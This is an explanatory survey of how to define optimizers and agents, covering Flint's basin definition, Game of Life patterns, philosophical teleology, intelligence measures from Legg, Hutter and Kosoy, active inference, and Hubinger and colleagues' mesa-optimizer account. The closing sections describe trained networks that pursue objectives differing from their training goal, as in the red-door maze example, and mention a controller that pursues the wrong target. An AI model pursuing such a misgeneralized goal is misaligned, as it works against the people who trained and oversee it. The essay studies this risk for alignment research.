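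### The bottle cap and the liver

Water that starts inside a capped bottle stays there, but a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. The basin is therefore the same as the target set, while the definition requires a larger basin.

The Johns Hopkins researcher objected that Flint had chosen this basin to get the result he wanted. One could instead start with all positions of the water molecules, inside and outside the bottle. If the bottle stands in a sealed room and has a cap that lets molecules in but not out, all the water eventually ends up in the bottle, so this cap makes an optimizing system. The objection is a fair criticism of the wording, which is easy to fix by defining the basin as the largest set of states from which the system reaches the target. The one-way cap then makes an optimizing system and an ordinary cap does not, regardless of what anyone chooses.

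Flint, by contrast, would rather drop the word "optimizer" than decide whether the liver is one. A person who works to make money can overcome many obstacles, so Flint counts the person and the economy together as an optimizing system. The person needs a liver to do this, but Flint thinks there is no answer to whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing, just as there is no answer to which part of a planet and its star is doing the orbiting.

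This avoids Filan's absurd conclusion, but it makes it harder to tell whether the danger from an AI system comes from the system or from the people using it. Flint allows that some systems do divide roughly into engine and object, and his idea of retargetability may help identify the engine. A small change in someone's brain could make them give their money away instead of saving it, but it is hard to think of a small change to their liver that would.

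### Attractors, heat and time

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, points out that the definition restates the standard idea of an attractor. In dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time under fixed rules, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a wide range of starting points. Flint himself says the two ideas are very close. Kosoy adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a disturbance will reach the target by definition. This is correct if a configuration describes the whole physical state, in which case robustness is just the size and shape of the basin. However, duality and retargetability aren't part of the usual theory of attractors, and they account for most of the difference between the robot and the ball. Kosoy's larger complaint, that agents also learn,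 is about agents rather than optimizing systems in general.

Another reader objected that no closed physical system fits the definition, because its entropy never falls and the target set therefore can't be smaller than the basin. When a ball comes to rest, it has warmed the ground and the air, and the motion of their molecules still depends on which slope the ball came down, so if a configuration specifies every molecule, different starting configurations lead to different final ones. The definition works only if the heat can escape and configurations leave out most of this detail, for example by recording just the ball's position. Thomas Kwa replied by suggesting that a system that narrows the possibilities by some number of bits must get rid of at least that many bits of entropy.

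Flint had considered a related problem, which is that any sealed chamber eventually runs out of power, and the house and its builders decay into a uniform gas. He suggests assuming an outside source of power, or asking only whether the system approaches its target up to some time T. He considers the universe's own drift towards disorder to be extremely weak optimization at most, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already disordered, so the target set makes up almost the whole basin.

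John Wentworth's main objection was that the definition requires time, while the mathematical idea of optimization doesn't. For example, a program can minimize (x − 3)² by setting the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and printing 3, without ever holding a worse answer that it then improves. Flint replied that many methods that look direct contain a step that works by repeated improvement, such as the square root in the quadratic formula. When a method really is direct, an error introduced halfway through doesn't shrink. He conceded that most people would still call direct methods optimization, but said he was interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target.

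A third participant thought the direct program qualified anyway, because its output cell ends up containing 3 whatever it contained before. Wentworth answered that the same reasoning would apply to every deterministic program that prints anything. The participant more or less accepted this, which would mean that the definition hardly distinguishes optimizers from other computer programs.

### How small must the target be?

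The target set has to be small compared with the basin, so the definition needs a way to measure their sizes. The square-root program shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Measured by length, nearly all of the number line between −22.4 and 22.4 leads to one of the two roots. But if we count the numbers that a computer can store in the usual 64-bit format, fewer than 2% of possible starts lead to a root. Almost half are so close to zero that the program stops immediately, and about half are so large that it crashes.

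How powerful an optimizer appears also depends on the choice of configuration space. A reader of *The ground of optimization* noted that one can add any number of variables to a system's description and have the system reset them all to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as one likes while the target stays the same size, so a trivial system looks like a powerful optimizer. Using only the simplest description would help, but people may disagree about which is simplest.

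This definition also needs a way to measure the size of a disturbance. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the example of switching off an AI system, a tiny physical change that ends the optimization completely. Ngo argued that measuring disturbances in an interesting way requires already knowing which part of the system is doing the optimizing.

Ngo also asked about someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. This person has no target set, because at any speed they would like to go faster. Ngo and Rohin Shah therefore suggested replacing the target set with a utility function that tends to rise. Flint worried that every system would then qualify as an optimizer, as with the trivial utility function.

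Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* also does without a target set, and instead uses an ordering of states that the system moves up. Each state's place in the ordering is fixed and doesn't depend on which states are likely to follow it. If a rocket is meant to bring samples back to Earth, nearly all states in which the samples aren't safely on Earth rank equally low. A rocket on its launch pad therefore ranks no higher than one that has exploded, and even on a successful flight the state doesn't move up the ordering until the samples are safely on Earth.

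The two accounts can disagree about a single run. Suppose the square-root program starts at 20, and estimates are ranked by how close they are to √2. The program jumps to −11.84, then −5.30, and eventually settles at −√2. Every step brings it closer to √2, so every step moves it up the ordering. But if √2 is the only target, 20 is outside Flint's basin and the run fails.

Altair admits that any path a system might follow fits some ordering, though he regards this problem as solved in a later draft. Flint's definition is harder to satisfy by choosing a target to fit the path, because the system must also reach that target from other starting points, but it is still possible, as in the billiard-ball example.

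### Patterns in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make Flint's terms exact in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on an endless grid, in which every cell is either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and all other cells are dead at the next step. Nothing in the rules marks off an agent from its surroundings. They match some of Flint's examples to well-known patterns:

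| Flint's example | Pattern | Behaviour | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block | Four live cells that stay as they are | No |
| Satellite | Glider | Travels diagonally, and doesn't return to its path after a collision | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Destroys gliders that hit it, and recovers | Yes |
| Ball with a robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Would move around looking for patterns to destroy | Yes |

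Krakovna and Kumar call the rest of the board the context. Putting a pattern *p* into its place in a context *c* gives the board c(p). Let P be a set of target boards and C a set of contexts. Then *p* is robust for P within C if, for every *c* in C, the board that starts as c(p) eventually reaches a state in P. The basin of attraction is the largest such C. For an eater, P could contain just the board with the eater alone on it, and C could contain contexts with gliders heading for the eater.

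Disturbances come from the starting context, not from outside changes to the board during the run. For example, a disturbance at step 50 is a glider in the starting context that takes 50 steps to arrive. This avoids having to explain what an intervention is in a world that follows fixed rules, but it excludes any disturbance that no starting context could produce.

A pattern is retargetable for several targets if there is one set of contexts in which, for each target, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that target. A glider gun, which keeps producing gliders, is retargetable because rotating it sends the gliders into a different quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a computer is also retargetable, because changing its input changes the output it reaches.

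Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, that change will happen by accident in some contexts. For instance, the computer pattern isn't robust in contexts that alter its input.

They don't settle how to measure a target's size. It could be the number of boards the target contains, the number of live cells on those boards or the length of the shortest program that describes the target, and none of these seemed clearly right. Without a measure, the definition is very easy to meet, because any pattern *p* reaches P at once in every context if P contains every board that includes *p* at the start.

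They also had to correct an early version that counted the empty board as an optimizing system. A lone live cell has no neighbours and dies at the next step, so a few scattered cells on an empty board soon die and leave it empty again. But scattered cells around a block, or around any other pattern that can persist, also soon die and leave only the pattern. They dropped the example because it would have made every finite pattern an optimizing system.

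The eater's and the block's records look similar, since both end up alone on the board. But the stray cells would have died anyway, whereas the glider would have kept going without the eater. Explaining why only the eater is interesting therefore seems to require a comparison with what would have happened without it, which Flint's definition was supposed to avoid.

### Nagel, Sommerhoff and the marble

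Philosophers of biology had already had much of this debate. Ernest Nagel's account, as Tugby describes it in *Teleology*, resembles Flint's. Nagel describes a system by variables for the states of its parts. Suppose the system's goal is to keep the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90%, and the animal drinks a litre of water. If nothing else changed, the blood would become too dilute. Nagel calls such a change a primary variation. The system is "directively organized" if its other parts change to compensate, as when the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less. The wider the range of primary variations it can compensate for, the more directively organized it is, which is close to what Flint means by robustness.

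The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 account looks at how a response matches its circumstances. When a gun tracks an aircraft, for example, the aircraft's course determines both where the aircraft will be and where the gun points, and only some combinations of the two lead to a hit. In his terms, the gun is "directively correlated" with the aircraft if it would also have pointed in the right direction for a range of other courses.

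The field theory in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) keeps Nagel's plasticity and persistence, but defines persistence as a tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance. A beetle that steers by polarized light is persistent in this sense if it returns to its course after a disturbance, wherever the course ends.

Unlike Flint, Nagel wanted a definition that excluded a marble in a bowl. He feared that one including it would apply to "well nigh all processes". Okasha notes that Nagel followed Sommerhoff in requiring the system's variables to be independent, meaning that any value of one is possible with any value of another. This rules out the marble, because its distance from the bottom fixes the force pulling it back. It doesn't rule out an animal's kidneys, since no law of nature fixes how hard they work when the animal drinks.

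Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several readings of this condition, and each lets in something unwanted or excludes something it shouldn't:

- If the system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the temperature changes the length of the band.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore the goal, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies.
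- If the disturbing and restoring forces must be independent, the blood system fails as well, because it works by matching one to the other.
- If those forces only need to become independent when someone takes the system apart, the marble qualifies, because smashing the bowl has that effect.

Bedau concludes that the marble has no goal because its movement has no value, not because it is too simple. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move the same way, but its movement would benefit the animal and so serve a goal. This account works well for biological cases but is less convincing for machines, because it implies that a machine that overcame every obstacle to produce something worthless to everyone would have no goal.

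Tugby wonders why Nagel's followers didn't accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree, as some recent writers do. Flint accepts this. He also agreed that adding a large black hole to a galaxy makes an optimizing system, an example of Kumar's that Ngo passed on. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree answers Nagel's fear only if the degrees differ enough to be informative, and nobody has yet supplied a measure of robustness that ranks a marble, a tree and a person.

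### Goals that nothing reaches

Definitions based on reaching a target are hard to apply when a system fails to reach it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse appears. The cat's behaviour fits waiting for a bird equally well, so it doesn't show what the cat is waiting for.

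Saying that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out doesn't adequately explain what it means for the cat to be waiting for one. Flint's definition already includes hypothetical cases like this, because it covers every state in the basin and not only the one that occurs. But the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and it isn't crouching there for cream. And if its owner would have offered it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, the cat would never have chased the mouse, although it was waiting for one. Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't help, because a complete list of possible obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is just whatever prevents success, the claim trivially says that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't.

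Systems that always miss their target are an even harder case for Flint's definition. If the step in the square-root program is 0.2 instead of 0.001, the estimate goes from 1 to 1.8 and then to about 0.01. It climbs back towards √2, overshoots and keeps missing. The program has the same function to minimize and the same feedback, but there is no basin around √2, so on Flint's definition it isn't an optimizing system with that target. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have recognized the fault as feedback without enough damping, and they regarded such machines as having a purpose.

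Tugby concludes that being directed at a goal may be a real property of a system, distinct from what the system would do in other circumstances and able to explain it. In the faulty program, the obvious place to look for that property is the code, where anyone can read which number the program is supposed to find.

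## What does an agent have that other optimizing processes lack?

Flint's definition excludes the faulty square-root program, but it includes many things that we wouldn't normally call agents. Vanessa Kosoy gives three examples: bacteria that spread an infection, runaway global warming, and a vacuum bubble (a hypothetical region of space in a lower-energy state that would keep expanding). If the danger from AI were just that of optimizing systems, it would include pandemics and climate change, which need very different solutions. Kosoy concludes that a definition of agents has to add something to optimization.

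### Learning which world you are in

Kosoy adds the ability to learn. An agent can steer any world in a class towards an outcome, without knowing in advance which one it is in. Suppose a machine has two buttons. In one world only the left button pays out, and in another only the right one does. A device that always presses left gets nothing in the second world. A learner that tries the left button once, and switches to the right if nothing comes out, does well in both.

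In Flint's terms, the learner has a larger basin of attraction if the machine's wiring counts as part of the starting state. But a system can have a large basin without learning, as a ball does when it rolls to the bottom of almost any valley without finding out anything about it. With the buttons, the action that works in one world fails in the other. Dovetail's *Agent* argues from cases like this that an agent needs information. To succeed reliably in both worlds, a system must use what it observes to tell them apart, so it must have some kind of model of its surroundings.

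A thermostat fails this test. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room even colder. A person operating the same switch would soon notice and do the opposite.

Natural selection is harder to classify. A population of bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic that its ancestors never met, although no single bacterium learns anything. If changes in a population count as learning, natural selection passes the test, and so do the infections that Kosoy wanted to exclude. Whether a chess program passes depends on the class of worlds, because it can beat many opponents it has never played but can't cope if someone changes the rules.

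No agent can succeed in every class of worlds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes two worlds in which an agent must make a permanent choice between actions A and B. In one world, A leads to a reward of −1 forever and B to +1 forever, and in the other the rewards are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by choosing, after which it can't switch. Even without such traps, learning can be very slow. If a world gives a reward only after the agent enters a 20-digit binary password, the agent may have to try about a million passwords.

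### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing a class by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They wanted a measure that could apply to people, flies, robots and chatbots alike. They noted that if survival or number of offspring were the test, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They instead let the environment send rewards, much as researchers use food to show an animal what they want it to do. The intelligence of a policy π is

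Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

Suppose the two button worlds are the only environments, that the left-button world takes 3 bits to describe and the right-button world takes 4. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/16. With ten presses, each worth up to 0.1, the scores are:

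| Policy | Reward if left pays | Reward if right pays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Always press right | 0 | 1 | 0.063 |
| Press at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
| Press left, and switch if it doesn't pay | 1 | 0.9 | 0.181 |

The learner gets the highest score even though it wastes one press in the second world. AIXI has the highest possible score across all computable environments. The measure comes in degrees and has no threshold for agency. Even a rock scores above zero, since some environments reward staying still.

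The scores also depend on the reference machine, the programming language used to measure complexity. In another language, the left-button world might take 12 bits and the right-button world only 1. Always pressing right would then score 0.5 and the learner 0.45, so a device that can't learn would count as more intelligent than one that can. Kosoy points out that some languages make even AIXI behave stupidly. If the simplest environments are ones where deviating from a certain action leads to permanently low reward, AIXI may repeat that action forever, even if the alternatives are harmless, because it never tries them.

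Another problem is that every system has to pursue the same reward. *Measuring Intelligence and Reverse-Engineering Goals* argues that a machine that maximizes paperclips isn't stupid just because it makes few staples. This matters for AI safety because a misaligned system may be very good at achieving something other than its reward. The post suggests measuring how well a system does things that help with almost any goal, such as getting energy. But by this measure bacteria do rather well, and a brilliant planner whose only goal is to die as soon as possible does badly.

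### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy's measure takes the goal as an input. Given a utility function, a prior (the starting probabilities of different worlds) and a baseline distribution over policies, it is

g(π) = −log₂ Pr(π′ has at least as much expected utility as π)

where π′ is a policy drawn at random from the baseline. This is Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, applied to policies instead of outcomes.

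Suppose the left-button world has probability 2/3, the right-button world has probability 1/3, and utility is the total reward. The expected utility is then 0.67 for always pressing left, 0.33 for always pressing right, and 0.97 for the learner. If the baseline gives these policies probabilities of 8/16, 7/16 and 1/16, in that order, the learner scores four bits, always pressing left scores 0.83 bits, and always pressing right scores zero. To score a machine that tries to avoid reward, one would reverse the sign of the utility function.

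To find out whether a system has a goal at all, Kosoy looks for a utility function U that is much simpler than the behaviour needed to maximize it. A policy has at least *g* bits of "goal-directed intelligence" if there are some U and some prior for which every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g

K is again the length of the shortest program, and D is the amount of information that the prior adds to a standard prior that favours simple worlds. If U takes 300 bits to specify, D is 100 and every policy that does as well takes at least 1,000 bits, the system has at least 600 bits of goal-directed intelligence. The twitching robot's trivial utility function takes about as many bits as the robot's policy, so it gives a score of about zero.

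Changing the programming language shifts this score by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for all policies. This improves on Legg and Hutter's measure, but the shift could still be larger than the length of a thermostat's entire description.

The formula gives low scores to some obvious optimizers. A program could consist of a utility function, a prior and a short instruction to try every plan and choose the best. It might optimize extremely well, but its score would be low because it is only slightly longer than its utility function and prior. When a reader raised this objection to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replied that the formula was only a toy model and that a realistic version would also count computing time. In one such version, searching through all strings of *n* bits counts as about the same added length as storing *n* bits, so the short program's search adds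 to its measured length.

Kosoy hopes this approach can answer Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. She conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has an almost unique utility function. A reader pointed out that if a Go program never reaches some strange position, assigning that position slightly lower utility shouldn't change the program's strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair it.

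### Finding the agent in the physical world

To apply either measure, someone must first specify which physical events are the agent's actions and observations. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) tries to do without this boundary and argues that it also makes agents reason badly. The laws of physics don't specify where an agent is, so an agent like AIXI needs extra rules to translate physics into what its camera shows. It then judges theories by how simply they describe the camera's pixels. "If every pixel turns black, the laws of physics change" is a fairly simple theory in those terms, so the agent would take seriously the possibility that covering its camera with a towel could change the laws of physics.

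Kosoy and Appel's agent instead has beliefs about how the physical world depends on the outputs of programs. The bridge transform computes from these beliefs which programs the universe runs. Suppose a lamp would be on with a probability of 90% if a certain program's output were 1, and 30% if it were 0. The output changes the lamp's probability by 60 percentage points, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 60%. The agent is wherever the universe runs its code. Its intelligence is again the improbability of a random policy doing at least as well. Orseau and Ring (2012) earlier proposed, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify.

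This removes the boundary, but the agent's beliefs must already include how the lamp would differ if the program's output were different. MacAskill's example of two calculators gives reason to doubt that there is always a fact about which program a physical object runs. Kosoy and Appel also suggest using priors that favour simplicity, so the choice of programming language still matters.

Their theory also restricts what an agent can value. The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look might always reveal the program somewhere. The agent can therefore never prefer that the universe run fewer programs. Suppose it cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. It must rank having neither as the worst outcome and having both as the best, so it can't prefer to avoid the green room. For such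 an agent, nothing could be worse than the destruction of the universe, whereas people can imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy considered this the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the restriction with a new bridge transform that, roughly, assumes the universe runs no more programs than it has to.

### Choosing between gambles

Altair draws the line elsewhere, between processes that need only an ordering of states and agents, which also need utilities. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he gives the example of five states, from A (the worst) to E (the best), and an agent that starts in C. It can choose between two gambles:

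- a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D
- a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E

As with the three coins, the ordering doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the states have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. If E's utility were slightly higher, the second would be better.

Altair says that gradient descent, the step-by-step method the square-root program uses, doesn't have this problem because it just moves downhill. Natural selection doesn't have it either, because mutations occur at random and some organisms die. He allows that someone might be able to describe these processes as calculating expected utilities, but he has never needed such a description to understand optimization.

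Some objections concern whether utilities are necessary. One participant pointed out that an agent only has to produce an action, which it could do by picking one of the gambles at random. Another objected that everything, including gradient descent, has a utility function in the trivial sense, and suggested counting only functions that never become indifferent between all possible futures, to exclude a table whose "goal" is to sit still. MacDermott described a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. One could turn these frequencies into something like utilities, though he admitted that using them to measure how well the ball optimizes would be rather circular.

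Natural selection can also produce results that look like choices between gambles. Suppose one strain of bacteria doubles every day, while another is equally likely each day to multiply sixfold or die out. The second strain has the higher expected growth, but its chance of surviving ten days is only 1 in 1,024. Selection will almost always leave the first strain, even though nothing in the process compared the odds. So Altair's distinction must concern how a system chooses, and he does say that an agent can model the probable results of its actions.

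Understood this way, Altair's criterion makes a backgammon program a better candidate for an agent than a traditional chess program. The chess program chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will make the best reply, so only the ranking of positions affects its choice. Changing its scores for three positions from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 100 wouldn't change its moves. The backgammon program has to average over rolls of the dice, so the same change could make it play differently. The criterion also admits a simple betting machine that multiplies odds by payouts and can't learn anything.

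### Acting to make predictions come true

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes an agent as a system that acts to make its predictions come true. Levine compares this account with the utility view. In both, the agent has a model of how the world works, beliefs about things it can't observe directly, and a policy for acting. The utility maximizer updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' theorem, while the "active predictor" uses the best approximation it can.

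They also represent goals differently. The active predictor has a goal distribution *g*, which gives high probabilities to the observations it would like to receive. It chooses a policy π with a low expected free energy:

F(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at time *t*, and zₜ is the hidden state of the world. The first sum is how surprising the agent's observations would be, on average, to someone who expected its goals to come true. The second is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from those observations.

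Suppose an animal's goal distribution gives "warm" a probability of 90% and "cold" 10%. Feeling warm has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and feeling cold has a surprise of 3.32 bits. If the animal has an 80% chance of staying warm where it is, its expected surprise is 0.79 bits. If moving into the sun raises this chance to 99%, its expected surprise falls to 0.18 bits, so the animal moves unless staying would teach it enough to make up the difference.

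Without the second sum, this is ordinary utility maximization with log g(x) as the utility of each observation. Wentworth's conversion of utilities into probabilities works the same way. The second sum makes the active predictor value information for its own sake. A utility maximizer wants information only if it might use it, but working out when it might be useful takes a lot of planning, and Levine describes the extra term as a less demanding substitute. The second sum also makes the scale of the utilities matter. Changing the animal's goal distribution from 90% and 10% to about 98.8% and 1.2% doubles the gap in utility between warm and cold. This wouldn't change a utility maximizer's behavior, but the active predictor would give up less warmth for information.

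*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) notes that researchers who build reward-maximizing systems have always had to add rules of thumb to make them behave intelligently. This favours a theory that includes curiosity from the start, but it doesn't show that the utility view is a special case of active inference. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) gives several examples against that claim, and finds that active inference agents and utility maximizers become equivalent if one limits the information the utility maximizer can process. The formula for expected free energy also lacks an agreed foundation. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) says that people can justify the formula by the intuitive plausibility of its various formulations, and sets out to formalize the problem of deriving these from a single starting point.

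"Making predictions come true" is also a slightly misleading description. An agent that only tried to make its observations predictable would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual replies are that the agent values information and that darkness can be surprising under its goal distribution. But the goal distribution is then separate from what the agent actually expects and has the same role as a utility function, so an observer who wants to know whether a system has goals still has to find them.

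Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, tries to define agency independently of any particular goal. On this definition, an agent sustains itself by balancing curiosity with empowerment, which measures how much its actions can affect what it later senses. An agent that can reliably bring about four different results has two bits of empowerment. Kapelko admits that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds". The definition also implies that a system isn't acting as an agent when its behaviour affects neither curiosity nor empowerment, which would usually rule out someone choosing tea over coffee simply because she likes it.

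What active inference counts as an agent depends on how one uses it. *The Two Conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes a design for intelligent systems from a general theory of agency, and notes that judging systems by the theory is bound to favor the design, because both use the same mathematics. In its broadest form, the theory applies to anything that keeps itself within a characteristic range of states, including trees and Kosoy's bacteria, since one can describe any such system as if it were making predictions. Levine's narrower version requires the system to have beliefs about hidden states and use them to choose a policy. A felled tree that grows back would qualify only if something inside it worked this way, which its regrowth alone doesn't show.

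## Must an optimizer contain a search and a stored objective?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition that depends on what happens inside a system. A system is an optimizer, under this definition, if it searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it runs no algorithm, and neither does a tree unless something in it compares options.

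Hubinger and colleagues had trained neural networks in mind. Training is a search, usually by gradient descent, for parameters that do well on a training objective. An image classifier trained this way is like the bottle cap, because training optimized it but it doesn't optimize anything. Training could also produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and they call the training process the base optimizer. The network ranks its options by a mesa-objective, which may differ from the base objective that training used to rank networks.

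Suppose a network gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. It could learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and either would earn the full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a network that searches for red things would skilfully find its way to those objects instead of the doors.

### Why the definition looks inside

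Hubinger and colleagues contrast the mesa-objective with a behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, since the trivial utility function fits its behaviour. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explains why a behavioural definition isn't enough even for systems with real goals. If two networks behave identically in training, their behaviour can't explain why training produced one and not the other. The explanation depends on which internal structures training tends to produce, for instance simple ones. To predict whether training will produce optimizers, we therefore need to know what an optimizer looks like inside.

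One reason to expect an optimizer to contain search is that a search program can be short. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a general method for finding routes. A training process that favors short programs might therefore find the general method, even if it trains on only one maze. A penalty on running time would instead favor ready-made responses.

Search also helps when situations vary a lot. Suppose the training process has P bits of optimization power to spend, and the network will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. It costs f(x) bits to build a network whose own search supplies *x* bits in each situation. The rest goes into ready-made responses, which have to be divided among the N situations, so the total for each one is

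(P − f(x)) / N + x

Say P is 1,000 and each bit of search uses up 50 of it. Search alone then supplies 20 bits per situation, however many situations there are. Ready-made responses alone supply 100 bits per situation when there are 10 situations, but only 10 bits when there are 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this toy model makes many questionable assumptions.

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan asked for a definition of "optimizer" that people could check against a program's source code, so that they wouldn't unknowingly run a network that does its own optimizing. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that nobody had developed one, as far as he knew. Hubinger and colleagues also say that no general and precise definition exists, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer.

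Even when code is readable, someone who finds a stored objective still has to find out how the program uses it. In the interview, Filan imagines a maze program with a stored function called "my_utility", which gives longer paths higher scores, and a procedure called "my_maximizer", which picks the path with the lowest score. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Hubinger answers that its real objective is the negative of the stored one. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in behaviour, which stays the same when both the reward and the planner are reversed.

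### Selection and control

Abram Demski objects in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process tries options, gets a score for each and keeps the best, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, can't go back and try a different path, and each decision affects what it can do next.

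Selection is also easier to measure than control, because the options and the objective are explicit and an observer can compare the result with a random choice. To measure control, an observer has to imagine the paths that the system didn't take, which again raises the problem of choosing a default.

Demski's examples form a rough scale:

| System | How it works | Stored target? | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
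| Bottle cap | Does one job without sensing or moving | No | No |
| Thermostat | Senses the temperature and corrects it | Yes | No |
| Plant | Corrects many things in complicated ways | None apparent | No |
| Guided missile | Tracks its target with a simple world model and steers by formula | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Compares many possible moves before making one | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents before that point. A powerful controller that doesn't search might also pursue the wrong target very effectively, though it wouldn't plan a betrayal.

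A chess program is a controller, because it gets one chance to play each game and every move counts, but it chooses its moves with a search. A search can also contain a controller. If testing an option is slow, the search has to decide what to test next, and it can't recover the time a bad test takes. Some algorithms build a model of which options are likely to score well, and could search that model to plan the next test.

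It is hard to draw an exact line between selection and control. Perfect feedback doesn't separate them, because gradient descent, a form of selection, often works with noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Demski's best candidate is that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. But natural selection seems to be a clear case of selection, and it has no final output that the earlier generations served only to produce. Demski ends up unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of object or two ways of analysing the same object.

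John Wentworth suggests distinguishing searches by whether the options are in the world (the territory) or in a model of it (a map). Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. They could compare the rocks one by one on a balance, which is a search in the territory. Or they could weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search that, which is a search in a map. Both searches can follow the same steps. On this view, natural selection differs a great deal from a person making a plan because natural selection has to produce real organisms to test them, although Demski counts both as selection.

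A map takes work to build, but people can start before they know what they will need it for, and then use it for many tasks. The same spreadsheet of rock weights would also help someone find the lightest rock, but not the prettiest. A search in the territory can't go wrong because of an outdated map. One reader doubted that the difference is fundamental, since a map is also a physical object and the search just uses information stored elsewhere. Wentworth's distinction still helps explain why a search isn't enough for successful steering, since a planner that searches thoroughly may never reach its goal if its map is badly wrong.

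### People, and networks that don't search

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of mesa-optimizers. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes. It produced plants, which they say only follow ready-made responses, and humans, who can plan in completely new situations and may decide not to have children.

Critics reply that people don't fit the definition, because presumably no part of the brain stores an objective function for us to maximize. In the interview, Filan mentions jumping at a loud noise, doing what the calendar says and cooking when hungry, none of which involves a search through all possible futures. Hubinger answers that people clearly do search some of the time, for instance when they choose a long-term strategy, but he concedes that they are a "relatively non-central" example and doesn't claim to know their mesa-objective. A strict requirement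 for a stored objective may exclude the one highly capable case that everyone agrees on, but if the requirement is loose enough to include people, it is no longer clear what an inspector should look for.

The definition may also exclude dangerous networks. OpenAI Five, a system that played the computer game Dota 2 at a professional level, behaved as if it were trying to win. Hubinger guesses that it consisted mostly of heuristics and had no very coherent internal objective. Critics give the example of a small network that learned to go to the nearest key in a game with keys and chests. It does no explicit search, but it behaves as if its goal were to collect as many keys as possible. They prefer to study the failure itself, in which a network keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for the wrong goal. The network in the maze with red doors could fail this way even if it had only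 learned to walk towards anything red. Hubinger accepts that the definition doesn't cover every model worth worrying about.

### What else could the system easily become?

Another proposal requires neither a search nor a stored objective. Under this proposal, a system is an optimizer if, for each of a wide range of objective functions, a short change to its description gives a system that does unusually well on that function. The change must be much shorter than a description of such a system from scratch. A person qualifies because "the same person, but obsessed with paperclips" is a short change. So does a planning program, because replacing its objective is a short change.

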